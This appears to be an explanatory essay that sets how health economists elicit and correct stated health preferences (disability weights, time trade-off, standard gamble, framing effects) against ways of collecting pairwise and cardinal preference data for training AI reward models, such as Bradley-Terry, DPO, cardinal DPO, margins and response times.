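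Respondents compared brief descriptions of two imaginary people, written in everyday language, and said which person was healthier. Interviewers asked 13,902 people fifteen such questions each, face to face in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania and by telephone in the United States. Another 16,328 people from 167 countries volunteered for an online version, and 93% of them had been in higher education. A computer paired the health states at random.

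The researchers then fitted a probit model, which resembles the Bradley-Terry model but takes its probabilities from a bell curve instead of a logistic one. If 69% of people say that state A is healthier than state B, the states' scores are 0.5 apart, and if 84% say so, they are 1 apart. The model gave each of the 220 health states a score based on 379,492 comparisons, and each state appeared in more than 3,000 of them on average. A reward model rarely gets more than a few judgments of any one answer, so it has to predict scores from the features of the text.

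As with a reward model, the zero point and unit of these scores were arbitrary. To set them, one version of the online survey asked population health equivalence questions about 30 of the states. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) describe such questions in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*. One health programme has saved 1,000 people from an illness that kills quickly. Another has saved between 1,500 and 10,000 people from a lifelong illness that doesn't kill. Respondents say which programme did more good. If they split evenly when the second programme helped 2,000 people, two cases of the lifelong illness are as bad as one death, so the illness has a weight of 0.5. If they split evenly at 10,000, the weight is 0.1.

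Salomon and colleagues used the 30 states to find a formula that converts scores into weights, then applied it to all 220. The formula is a straight line between the score and the log odds of the weight, log(w/(1 − w)). Suppose a state with a score of 0 has a weight of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and a state with a score of 2 has a weight of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. A state with a score of 1 then has odds of 1 to 3, which is a weight of 0.25. The formula never gives a weight above 1, so no state can be weighted as worse than death.

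The highest weight was 0.76, for acute schizophrenia. About a quarter of the states had weights below 0.05, so living with one of them for twenty years counts as a smaller loss than dying a year early.

### How far people agreed

Scores from each survey correlated at 0.9 or higher with those from all the surveys combined, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The correlation was 0.89 even between the scores of the highly educated online volunteers and those of the respondents in Tanzania, who had the least schooling on average. Salomon and colleagues took this as strong evidence against the view that judgments of disability vary widely between cultures.

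But the correlations show only that people in different countries agree about who is healthier. Respondents to the household surveys never compared illness with death, so Bangladeshis and Americans could put the states in the same order and still disagree about how many cases of blindness are as bad as one death. A correlation would not detect this, because it stays the same when one country's values are all twice as large as another's. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* also cites some evidence of local differences, from a household survey in Cape Town whose weights differed significantly from the global ones.

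For the next edition, *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added answers from 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Most weights changed little. When the survey repeated a pair of health states, 71% of people gave the same answer both times.

The questions about health programmes went much worse. The share of people who chose the second programme should have risen steeply as the number it helped rose from 1,500 to 10,000, but Haagsma and colleagues found an increase of only 12 percentage points among people with the least education and 19 points among those with the most. The severity of the illness also made little difference, which suggests that many people were answering at random. The researchers therefore discarded these answers and kept the scale from 2010. The 2013 weights draw on comparisons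 from more than 60,000 people, but their position between full health and death still depends on 30 health states that online volunteers judged.

An error in that scale would not affect the ranking of diseases, but it could greatly change how illness compares with death. If the correct odds were all twice as high, a weight of 0.5 would become 0.67 and one of 0.05 would become 0.095, so the estimated burden of common, mild conditions would almost double. The study's 2021 edition still used weights from these surveys, as *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* describes.

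### What the descriptions left out

Respondents had only short descriptions to judge from. In the 2010 edition, complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033, which rose to 0.215 after the researchers added that the person has difficulty communicating and relating to others. The weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 after they added incontinence. Both increases are far larger than the usual differences between countries. *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study* doubts that the descriptions of headaches are accurate or adequate. Migraine has a weight of 0.441 and tension-type headache only 0.037, although both descriptions mention difficulty in daily activities.

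Some critics object to asking who is healthier, because it isn't clear what it means for a blind person to be more or less healthy than someone with depression. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.20 when the study began asking this question, and Salomon and colleagues suggest this may be partly because people were judging health and not well-being. *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease* defends measuring health instead of well-being. Many people adapt to paraplegia and live excellent lives, so a measure of well-being might hardly count it as a loss, even though they cannot walk.

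## Can choices between two answers show how much better one is?

Suppose one of a chatbot's answers contains an obvious typo and another recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. A developer shows raters each answer next to a corrected version, and in both cases 99% prefer the correction. The Bradley-Terry model converts that share into a reward difference of log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, so it scores the two corrections as equally valuable. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses a similar example to argue that developers are collecting the wrong kind of data.

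### When training has to choose

The relative importance of the two corrections matters because training may not be able to make both. A model has limited capacity and the KL penalty keeps it close to its starting point, so improving one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 comparisons held out of a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the comparisons it ended higher than it began.

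Suppose one version of the model corrects the drug dose and another corrects typing errors in two other answers. RLHF adds up rewards over prompts, so it favors the second version, 9.2 to 4.6. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, the true value of the medical correction is 100 and that of each stylistic one is 0.2, so the first version should score higher, 100 to 0.4.

### What comparisons cannot settle

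Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best available model if its only data are ordinal comparisons between answers to the same prompt. In their proof, two models differ on only two prompts. One model gives the better answer to the prompt about the drug, and the other gives the better-spelled answer to the second prompt. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the drug and the other cares more about spelling. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that uses only those comparisons must return the same model to both developers, which is the wrong one for one of them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

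*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) quantifies how bad the wrong model is. It treats a pretrained model as a collection of "circuits", each a way of answering, and further training as learning which circuit to use for which prompt. The model cannot distinguish all prompts, so it has to use the same circuit for many of them. The training method can request any number of comparisons, and the comparisons contain no errors.

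The table adds numbers to one of their examples. It shows the value of three circuits' answers to three prompts that the model cannot tell apart.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |

Circuit C is the best choice overall, but it doesn't give the best answer to any prompt. A wins four of its six comparisons, C wins three and B wins two. Earlier research found that standard RLHF is equivalent to a voting rule that counts such wins, so RLHF would choose A. If C's answers were worth only 0.1 each, every comparison would have the same winner as before, but A would be the right choice.

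Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen with any pretrained model and any training method. There are always some values for which the best trainable model beats the one the method produces by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits. Ignoring constants, a model with 100 circuits could do ten times worse than the best trainable one. The proof sorts prompts into groups that the model has to treat almost alike, then chooses values so that each group needs a different circuit.

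Both theorems hold for any number of error-free comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum show that the data may not determine which model is best, even when there are only two candidates and the difference between them is trivial. Zhao and colleagues show that the loss can be large, but their result depends on modeling training as a choice among circuits. It also describes the worst case, and the loss under real values may be much smaller.

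They do give a realistic example of a circuit like C. A model that checks its own work may do better over many problems, but when a direct answer is also correct, the checking just makes the response look long-winded. They asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to act as the rater on 50 reasoning and mathematics questions, choosing between two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. It chose the one without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Human raters might mind backtracking less.

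A small amount of cardinal data greatly reduces the worst-case loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps this loss within a constant factor. The number of cardinal questions it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of circuits. Zhao and colleagues suggest that raters could flag especially poor answers or say how strong a particular preference is.

### What errors reveal about strength

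Raters make mistakes, and the random utility model uses how often they do to estimate how much better one answer is than another. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 88% prefer C to D, then under the logistic formula the difference in value between C and D is twice that between A and B. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that comparisons can be enough to train the best model when errors follow this formula.

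But the errors have to follow the right formula. In another version of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing A is V_A/(V_A + V_B), which depends on the ratio of the two values instead of their difference. Raters would then split 67 to 33 between answers worth 2 and 1, and also between answers worth 200 and 100, although the difference in value is a hundred times as large in the second pair. Zhao and colleagues prove that with errors of this kind, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the number of circuits.

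The two versions make the same predictions if the values in one are the logarithms of the values in the other, so no set of choices can show which version is right. Linked comparisons can only test what the two have in common. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, both versions predict that 88% will prefer A to C, so a share of 75% would count against both.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that the scale parameter, which cannot be separated from strength of preference using choices alone, can also vary from prompt to prompt. Anyone can see a typing error, but raters who know little about medicine may split 70 to 30 on a drug dose. The model would then score correcting the dose as much less valuable than correcting the typing error.

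Even with the right formula and equal noise, strong preferences are hard to tell apart. A difference in value of 4.6 produces 99% agreement, and a difference of 6.9 produces 99.9%. If 100 people judge each pair of answers, the chance that they all agree is 37% for the first difference and 90% for the second. Developers rarely collect close to 100 judgments of the same pair. In the training data that Khorasani and colleagues took from HelpSteer3, a public collection of human preferences, 22,112 of 22,756 prompts have only one pair of answers, so those prompts have no linked comparisons that could help measure the difference.

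### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers directly, having them rank two answers to a prompt and state their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Money is the common unit, much as years of life are when health economists anchor their values.

Training then looks for rewards that minimise

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

where w is the stated price of moving from answer y to answer y′. As with DPO, a developer can train the language model on this objective without a separate reward model. Whitfill and Slocum call that version cardinal DPO, or CDPO. They prove that RLHF with rewards fitted to the prices finds the best available model if the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers, and if each price equals the true difference in value.

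Whitfill and Slocum published CardinalPrefs, a dataset of more than 25,000 judgments from five labelers. The prompts and answers came from Anthropic's HH data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In one example, one response fully answered a question about data structures and the other was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the label was 6.34. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" adequately, and the label was 0.13.

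The labelers reported that naming a price made each item take roughly 6 to 10% longer, so a budget that pays for 1,000 ordinary comparisons would pay for about 910 to 940 with prices. That loss is small if the prices contain real information about how strongly people prefer one answer.

Whitfill and Slocum report that CDPO predicted prices it had not seen with 55.92% less squared error than ordinary DPO, and they take this as evidence that the prices reflect strength of preference. They argue that the errors would have been similar if the prices had added only noise. But CDPO is trained to minimise squared error and DPO is not, so CDPO could have the smaller error even if the prices revealed nothing about strength. Suppose the price of every preferred answer were a random number averaging 1. CDPO would learn to predict about 1 each time, while DPO might predict 3 for pairs that look easy.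 A fairer test would shuffle the prices among the comparisons, keep the preferred answers the same, and train CDPO again.

Another experiment gives better evidence. Labelers chose between answers to three prompts and priced the differences. They then said which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed only on those prompts. CDPO picked the model the labeler preferred in 90.3% of 401 trials, and DPO in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in only 48 trials, where CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16, counting ties as right for both.

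So prices add up to something close to a person's overall verdict, at least over three prompts. But the labelers may have reached that verdict partly by remembering their own prices. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several set-ups in a pilot and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the true advantage may be smaller.

They then trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on differences in score from an existing reward model, which stood in for the labelers. CDPO earned 50% more reward than DPO on average, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. These simulated prices had no errors, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

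The gains were smaller with the human prices. The table, except for its last row, shows how often each trained model favoured the answer people had preferred.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
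| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, CDPO loses some accuracy on style and gains some where more is at stake. But neither model is much better than chance on the full set. The figures for style are exactly six ninths and five ninths, so that row may be based on very few comparisons. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose by 55% in relative terms, but CDPO still lost about 94% of the time. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods were within half a percentage point of each other.

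The results also depend heavily on the strength of the KL penalty. With a weaker penalty, CDPO favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO 50%. With a stronger one, both fell to 34%. Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for these results, so it is hard to know how much of the difference between the methods would reappear in a second training run.

### Are the prices reliable?

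A health economist would probably treat this study as a pilot. The labelers never had to pay, so they could name amounts they would not really spend. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis to support their view that real and hypothetical payments do not differ much. Exaggeration would do no harm if everyone doubled every price, because that would only change the unit. But people may exaggerate more for improvements that sound important, such as safety, and training would then give those improvements too much weight.

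Five people are also too few to show how values vary. Whitfill and Slocum want to learn a single developer's preferences, so they need labelers who judge as the developer would, not a representative sample of the public. On a small test set, the labelers agreed with one another about 67% of the time. Only one person judged each item in the training data, so nobody could average out individual errors. Labelers also earned bonuses for agreement, which gave them a reason to guess what others would answer instead of stating their own values.

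The method assumes that value is proportional to money, so a $5 improvement is worth exactly five $1 improvements. This is reasonable for small sums, but someone who would pay 10 cents to remove a typing error may not have $100,000 to prevent a medical error she considers a million times worse. The prices may therefore understate the largest differences, which the method is supposed to capture.

People's willingness to pay also tends to rise too little with the size of the benefit. If a labeler would pay $5 to correct an error that harms one user and $8 to correct one that harms a thousand, CDPO will treat the second correction as only 1.6 times as valuable. The Global Burden of Disease questions about health programmes had a similar weakness. Researchers can test for it by asking one group to price a small improvement and another group to price a larger version of it, but Whitfill and Slocum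 report no such test.

Combining prices from different people also requires an assumption about why their prices differ. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's prices by their standard deviation, so prices of $1, $2 and $3 from one person become identical to prices of $10, $20 and $30 from another. This is right if the second person just uses larger numbers, but wrong if she saw more medical questions or cares more about the quality of answers. The dataset also mixes two kinds of number. For some items, labelers stated how valuable an improvement was relative to a reference improvement worth 1, instead of giving a price.

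### Grades and agreement

Some raters already grade how much better one answer is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of using grades of 1 (slightly better), 2 (better) and 3 (much better). One subtracts the grade from the difference in reward inside the Bradley-Terry formula, so the model must separate the two answers by a wider margin. The other multiplies the loss by the grade, as if a "much better" comparison appeared three times in the data. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the multiplication method scored 92.7, while the margin method and ordinary training both scored 91.5.

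Raters often disagreed about the grades. Their agreement was 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers removed outlying answers and dropped comparisons with no clear winner. But this filtering may remove many of the contested questions on which a developer most needs human judgment.

Margins have had mixed results elsewhere. According to Lambert, Meta used them to train Llama 2 but dropped them for Llama 3 because the benefit had diminished. Khorasani and colleagues added margins to DPO and compared the resulting models with their ordinary DPO counterparts, using a reward model as the judge. The eight-billion-parameter model won 54.75% of the time (95% interval 51.4% to 58.2%), and the one-billion-parameter model won only 50.6% of the time.

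Khorasani and colleagues also checked whether grades predict what another rater will choose. They looked at comparisons where all the other raters preferred the same answer. The remaining rater agreed 96% of the time when those raters had given low grades, and every time when they had given higher grades. Grades therefore contain some information about how reliable a preference is, but this test cannot show whether a high grade reflects a large difference in value or just an easy judgment.

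Agreement among raters can indicate how strong a preference is. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used a dataset in which four people had judged each pair of answers. They trained reward models to predict larger differences in reward for pairs on which more people agreed. This raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Using the strength that raters had stated, "slight" or "clear", raised it by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. But measuring agreement requires several judgments of every pair, and it would still treat the typing error and the drug dose alike if everyone preferred both corrections.

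### Response times

Response times cost almost nothing to collect. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold, so she decides faster when the difference in value is larger. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a version in which, for a difference of r, the chance of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

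P = 1/(1 + exp(−2r)) and T = tanh(r)/r

If r rises from 2 to 4, P rises from 98.2% to 99.97%, which would take very many answers to detect. T falls from 0.48 to 0.25, which is much easier to detect. Response times should therefore help most when preferences are strong and choices are least informative, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also concludes. Sawarni and colleagues prove that when rewards are a weighted sum of known features, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error with response times grows only polynomially.

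The method was tested on simulated response times. Kaufmann and colleagues tried real ones, which worked poorly even when compared only within the same rater. They suspect that the extra questions raters had to answer about each pair obscured the signal. A more basic problem is that a rater may spot a typing error in two seconds but need five minutes to check a drug dose, so her response times would suggest that spelling matters more.

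### Best-worst choices and comparing improvements

In best-worst scaling, people see several items and choose the best and the worst. With four items, these two choices settle five of the six possible pairwise comparisons. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) tested the method on how positive or negative people consider various terms. With a total of three answers per term, it was as reliable as a rating scale with ten answers per term. Reading four chatbot answers takes much longer than reading four short terms, so the method would probably save less effort in AI work. If all four chatbot answers respond to the same prompt, the choices also don't show how much that prompt matters compared with others.

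Developers could instead ask people to compare across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that nothing in the theory requires both answers to respond to the same prompt. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. A rater would see both corrections and say whether fixing the typing error or fixing the drug dose is the bigger improvement. If she chooses the drug dose, then

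r(safe dose) − r(dangerous dose) > r(correct spelling) − r(typing error)

This question is still ordinal, but it avoids Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility result because their two developers would answer it differently. It also avoids money and numerical grades. One answer doesn't show how much more correcting the drug dose matters, but many linked answers can narrow this down. For example, a rater could compare correcting the dose with correcting ten typing errors, then with correcting a hundred.

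Chittepu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 preferences and had GPT-4.1-mini judge which preferences were stronger. A separate reward model scored the trained model's answers above those of ordinary DPO 62.2% of the time. When differences between existing AI ratings were used as margins instead, that figure was 56.9%. The methods scored about the same on RewardBench. None of the strength judgments came from people, so it is unknown how consistently human raters would make them, or how much longer they would take to read two pairs of answers instead of one.

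## What distorts stated health preferences?

Asking people how strongly they feel helps only if their answers depend on what they value and not on how the researcher asks. Health economists have tested this many times by changing the wording or presentation of a question while keeping the facts the same. They call any resulting change in the answers a framing effect.

### Surviving or dying

Quaife and Chiandet (2025), in *You've Been Framed*, asked 752 women using contraception to make eight choices each between two contraceptives. The options differed in effectiveness, how often a woman has to take them and whether they contain hormones. Some women read what percentage of users would avoid pregnancy, and the others read what percentage would become pregnant. A percentage point of effectiveness mattered 18% more to the women who read about pregnancies. Going by the fitted weights, these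 women would give up about 3.2 points of effectiveness for a method without hormones, while the other women would give up about 3.9.

Loss aversion could explain this, because the negative wording presents pregnancy as a loss. But Veldwijk, Essers and colleagues (2016), in *Survival or Mortality*, found something close to the opposite when they surveyed Dutch people aged 55 to 65 about genetic screening for bowel cancer. Of those whose survey gave the chance of surviving the cancer, 56% ranked survival as the most important attribute, but only 8% of those whose survey gave the chance of dying from it ranked mortality first. Researchers therefore can't correct for framing with a standard factor, because they don't know in advance which way the bias will go.

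The way a survey describes one attribute can also change the weight people give to others. Smith, Ancillotti and colleagues (2022), in *Does It Matter How You Ask?*, randomly gave 1,119 Swedes one of three surveys about antibiotics, which stated how often a drug works, how often it fails, or both. The wording made no significant difference to the weight on that attribute, but it did change the weights on side effects and length of treatment. The predicted share of people choosing the best antibiotic ranged only from 92.4% to 95.2%, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the practical effect may be limited. But nearly everyone preferred that antibiotic, which left little room for the share to change. Under the logistic formula, a shift in value that moves a share from 92.4% to 95.2% would turn a 50–50 split into 62–38.

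Framing can also change how much people say they would pay. *Does Attribute Framing in Discrete Choice Experiments Influence Willingness to Pay?*, a 2009 study of bowel cancer screening, drew on 1,157 completed surveys from Australia. Some people read how many cancers a test finds and others read how many it misses, among other variations. The framing significantly changed both willingness to pay and the trade-offs people made between benefits and harms.

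The period that a risk covers also affects how people value reducing it. A contraceptive that is 95% effective over one year is about 86% effective over three, if the risk stays the same each year. Quaife and Chiandet showed every woman both kinds of figure, and found that women valued a percentage point 10% less over three years than over one. They point out that ordinary discounting of future benefits would produce a similar difference. But the same improvement also spans more percentage points over three years. Improving a contraceptive from 90% to 95% over one year is the same as improving it from 73% to 86% over three. If women value each of those 13 points only 10% less, the improvement looks more than twice as valuable when they see the three-year figures.

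People can express different preferences when asked to reject an option than when asked to choose one. In *Framing the Default*, people decided between two medicines, one cheaper than the other. Of those who had to choose one, 74.9% took the cheaper medicine, but of those who had to reject one, only 58.4% kept it. On the logistic scale, the cheaper medicine's lead falls from 1.09 to 0.34. A developer who asks raters which answer is worse may therefore end up with different rewards from one who asks which is better.

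Some changes in presentation make little difference. *Using discrete choice experiments to value benefits and risks in primary care* (2016), a thesis on breast screening, compared percentages alone with percentages plus icon arrays, which are grids where the number of coloured figures shows the risk. Among 1,000 women, the format affected neither their preferences nor the consistency of their choices, although people in interviews said the icons made the task more engaging.

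Veldwijk and colleagues recommend using more than one frame in both the pilot and the main survey. If half the respondents, chosen at random, see one frame and the rest see another, the researcher can measure how much the conclusion depends on the wording. The average of the two groups' answers is not necessarily the true value, since nobody knows which frame is closer to it.

### How often researchers check

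Equity-efficiency studies ask the public whether a health service should produce as much health as possible or accept less in total to distribute it more fairly. Their results vary widely. *Validity, Reliability, and Framing Effects in Equity-Efficiency Trade-Off Studies* (Chechulina, Chu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in British studies, the estimated weight on a small health gain for people with poor lifetime health ranged from 1, which means no priority, to 166.

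Differences in method might explain part of that range, but few researchers test for this. Chechulina and colleagues found 115 such studies from around the world. Only 29 of them examined validity (whether a survey measures what it is meant to), reliability (whether it gives the same result when repeated), or framing and similar effects. Of the ten that looked at framing or similar effects, five found nothing significant and three found that framing changed people's choices.

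The count of five is generous because it includes an experiment by Ali and colleagues in which people were only somewhat less averse to inequality when the scenario was concrete instead of abstract, and when they answered online. In another of the ten, researchers gave some respondents a short online lesson meant to help them think the questions through. Most still objected strongly to inequality, but a substantial minority now gave non-egalitarian answers. It is hard to say whether the lesson corrected a bias or introduced one.

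Of the 23 studies that assessed validity or reliability, 19 reported acceptable results or better, but some of the tests were easy to pass. Five studies checked only whether answers went in the direction the researchers expected, and in all five they did. A badly worded survey could pass that test and still exaggerate a preference tenfold.

### Why gambles give higher values than years of life

The choice of method can affect answers as much as the wording does. The standard gamble (SG), in which people state what risk of death they would accept to be cured, usually gives a health state a higher value than the time trade-off (TTO), in which they state how many years of life they would give up. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains much of the gap. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, care more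 about losses than gains, and treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are.

Suppose a woman's state is really worth 0.7 to her. If she weighed outcomes by their probabilities, she would accept a 30% risk of death to be cured. But if her present health is her reference point, a cure is a gain of 0.3 and death is a loss of 0.7. If losses count double, she is indifferent when the chance of a cure, p, satisfies

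0.3p = 2 × 0.7 × (1 − p)

This gives p = 0.82, so she accepts a risk of at most 18%, and the SG values her state at 0.82. People also tend to underweight large probabilities. If a 90% chance of a cure feels like 82% to her, she will accept the gamble only when the chance is at least 90%, and the SG will value her state at 0.90.

Her TTO value is likely to be lower because distant years count for less. *A Feasible Estimation of a “Corrected” EQ-5D Social Tariff* (Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues, 2024) models this by valuing T healthy years at T to the power b, where b is below 1 for most people. If b is 0.6, ten years in her state are as good to her as 5.5 healthy years, which gives a TTO value of 0.55. Loss aversion raises the TTO value, so the two biases may partly cancel, whereas both biases in the SG raise the value.

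The size of the upward bias in the time trade-off (TTO) depends on how long people expect to live. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2020) found that people treat their expected lifespan as a reference point. A 40-year-old who expects to reach 85 sees the next ten years as already hers, so she gives up few of them for better health, and her answer overstates the value of the health state. The standard gamble (SG) had a similar bias among younger people but not older ones.

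Small changes in procedure also affect the answers. Interviewers usually fix the number of years in poor health and search for the number of healthy years that the respondent considers equally good, but they can do the reverse. Earlier studies found that the usual order gives higher values. In *The way that you do it?*, Attema and Brouwer (2012) replaced the direct question with a series of choices, and the difference disappeared except at the shortest duration. But the values still depended on how many years the question covered.

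### Asking people which value is theirs

When the two methods disagree, no independent measure can show which is right, so Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2020), in *What is it going to be, TTO or SG?*, asked the respondents. They had 119 students value five health states with both methods. The students then saw their values on an interactive graph, said which method represented their view better, and could adjust the values.

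The students generally thought the TTO values fitted better, especially for severe states, and on average they adjusted values downwards. Both results fit the idea that the SG overstates how good a health state is. But judging a number on a graph is much like using a rating scale, which has its own biases, and students may know little about severe illness. The study is better evidence about which method to prefer than about the correct values.

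### Correcting the answers afterwards

A researcher can also estimate each person's biases and remove them from the answers, instead of changing the question. Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a correction based on prospect theory lowered the standard gamble value of one health state from 0.59 to 0.46. Curing someone of that state for a year would then gain 0.54 QALYs instead of 0.41, so a health service could justify spending about a third more on the treatment.

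The researchers interviewed 1,755 Spanish adults and excluded 79. Each person answered six questions about gambles, such as how many years of life for certain would be as good as a 50% chance of living sixteen years and a 50% chance of dying now. Someone who values all years equally and takes the probability at face value would say eight. Someone with a b of 0.6, to whom a 50% chance feels like 41%, would say 3.6. From the answers, the researchers could estimate each person's b and weighting of probabilities, and correct that person's values.

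The Spanish study's correction, which left out loss aversion, raised most TTO values for states better than death. For one state of moderate severity, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.54. The Dutch correction by Lipman, Attema and Versteegh covered loss aversion as well as discounting, and it generally lowered TTO values. Corrected values therefore still depend on which biases the researcher includes, and that choice can even affect whether the correction raises or lowers them.

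Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues also tested whether values carry over from a question without risk to one with risk. In their risky version of the TTO, a respondent compares two gambles, each with a 50% chance of immediate death. If she survives, one gives her ten years in the health state and the other gives her a shorter life in full health. Because the risk is the same in both gambles, she should give the same answer as in an ordinary TTO, even if she misjudges the probability, as long as she misjudges it equally in both.

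Among people who considered a state better than death, answers to the versions with and without risk differed significantly for 8 or 12 of the 18 states, depending on the statistical test. The differences went in both directions. A state with some problems in washing and dressing but no others averaged 0.77 without risk and 0.85 with it, while a state with severe problems in self-care and usual activities averaged 0.39 without risk and 0.30 with it.

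The correction cannot remove these differences, because for states better than death it applies the same b to both answers. The values of 10 or 11 states still differed after the correction. The two corrected value sets put the worst state at −0.70 and −0.47, so curing it for a year gains 16% more QALYs under the first. Part of that gap may arise because the two tasks use different procedures for states worse than death.

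Some economists think people have one set of values for certain outcomes and another for risky ones. Others think people have a single set, which each method distorts differently. The Spanish results are hard to explain under the second view, though unmeasured loss aversion could account for some of the differences. If the first view is right, no correction will make the methods agree, and a researcher should choose the method that resembles the decision she wants to inform.

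### Does it matter that nobody dies?

Respondents in these surveys give up years of life and take risks only hypothetically. Hypothetical bias is the difference between their answers and what they would choose if the choice were real. Researchers can't offer anyone a real gamble with death, so in *Hypothetical Bias in the SG and TTO*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2026) paid people for honest answers using a method called the Bayesian truth serum.

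The method asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It then rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. A person who prefers an option tends to expect more support for it than other people do, so she should expect her honest answer to be the most likely to earn the reward. This assumes that people start with the same expectations and update them correctly, and the researchers admit that they find it hard to explain to respondents why honest answers are the best way to earn the reward.

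Researchers tested incentives with 498 Dutch students and 1,298 American adults. The incentives made no difference to individual choices or average values in either the time trade-off (TTO) or the standard gamble (SG). The American survey also included a default answer, to give the incentives a better chance to improve on careless responses. The default affected TTO answers but not SG answers.

The result makes it unlikely that people answer wrongly because they have no reason to try. It is much weaker evidence that they would choose the same way in hospital, because a small payment for honesty doesn't make the illness real. Fitzgerald (2024) raises another objection to studies of this kind in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*. Most experiments measure how much some change, such as a different framing, affects people's answers,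 and real stakes might make that effect larger or smaller even if they don't change the average answer.

Researchers can sometimes compare forecasts from discrete choice experiments with what people did. The best evidence is still the pooled analysis by Zhang, Ho and colleagues, in which predictions were 89% accurate for people who took up a service and 52% accurate for those who didn't. The size of the forecast error depends on how popular the service is. A model with those accuracy rates predicts 81% uptake if 80% of people take up the service, but 56% if only 20% do. A hospital planning an unpopular screening programme could end up with almost three times as many places as it needs.

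Chechulina and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that rated the accuracy of such forecasts as moderate, and a study that made accurate predictions using a model that allowed people to differ in both their preferences and their consistency. Equity questions rarely have a real choice to compare answers with. The closest evidence in their review is an experiment by Comerford and colleagues, which set the same kind of question in the COVID-19 pandemic instead of an abstract scenario. With the pandemic setting, people were less likely to choose as if an extra year of life for the most privileged group were bad.

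### People who contradict themselves

The simplest test of consistency is to ask the same question twice. In one study that Chechulina and colleagues reviewed, 81% of people gave the same answer both times. In the Global Burden of Disease survey of 2013, 71% did.

If a two-option question is asked twice, 81% agreement could mean that everyone picks the option they prefer 89% of the time, or that 62% of people are perfectly consistent and 38% click at random. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would need to repeat several questions, because random clickers would change about half of their answers and the others would change none. Consistency is also weak evidence against bias, because a person who reads the mortality wording twice may give the same distorted answer both times.

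In a dominance test, respondents choose between two options, one of which is at least as good as the other on every attribute and better on at least one. Failing the test is only a rough sign of carelessness. Suppose 50 of 1,000 respondents click at random, and the better option leads by 4 units of value, so that a careful person picks it about 98% of the time. About 25 random clickers and 17 careful people will fail. A researcher who drops everyone who failed will lose those 17 careful people and still keep about 25 random clickers.

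Failure rates vary with the test. The rationality test in the Sichuan survey excluded 13% of respondents, while Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues excluded only 4.5% of theirs, or 79 people. Of these, 28 had given a more severe state a higher value than a milder one, and 51 had rated the same state as better than death by one method and worse by another. If the presence of risk changes how people value a state, some of those 51 may have been consistent.

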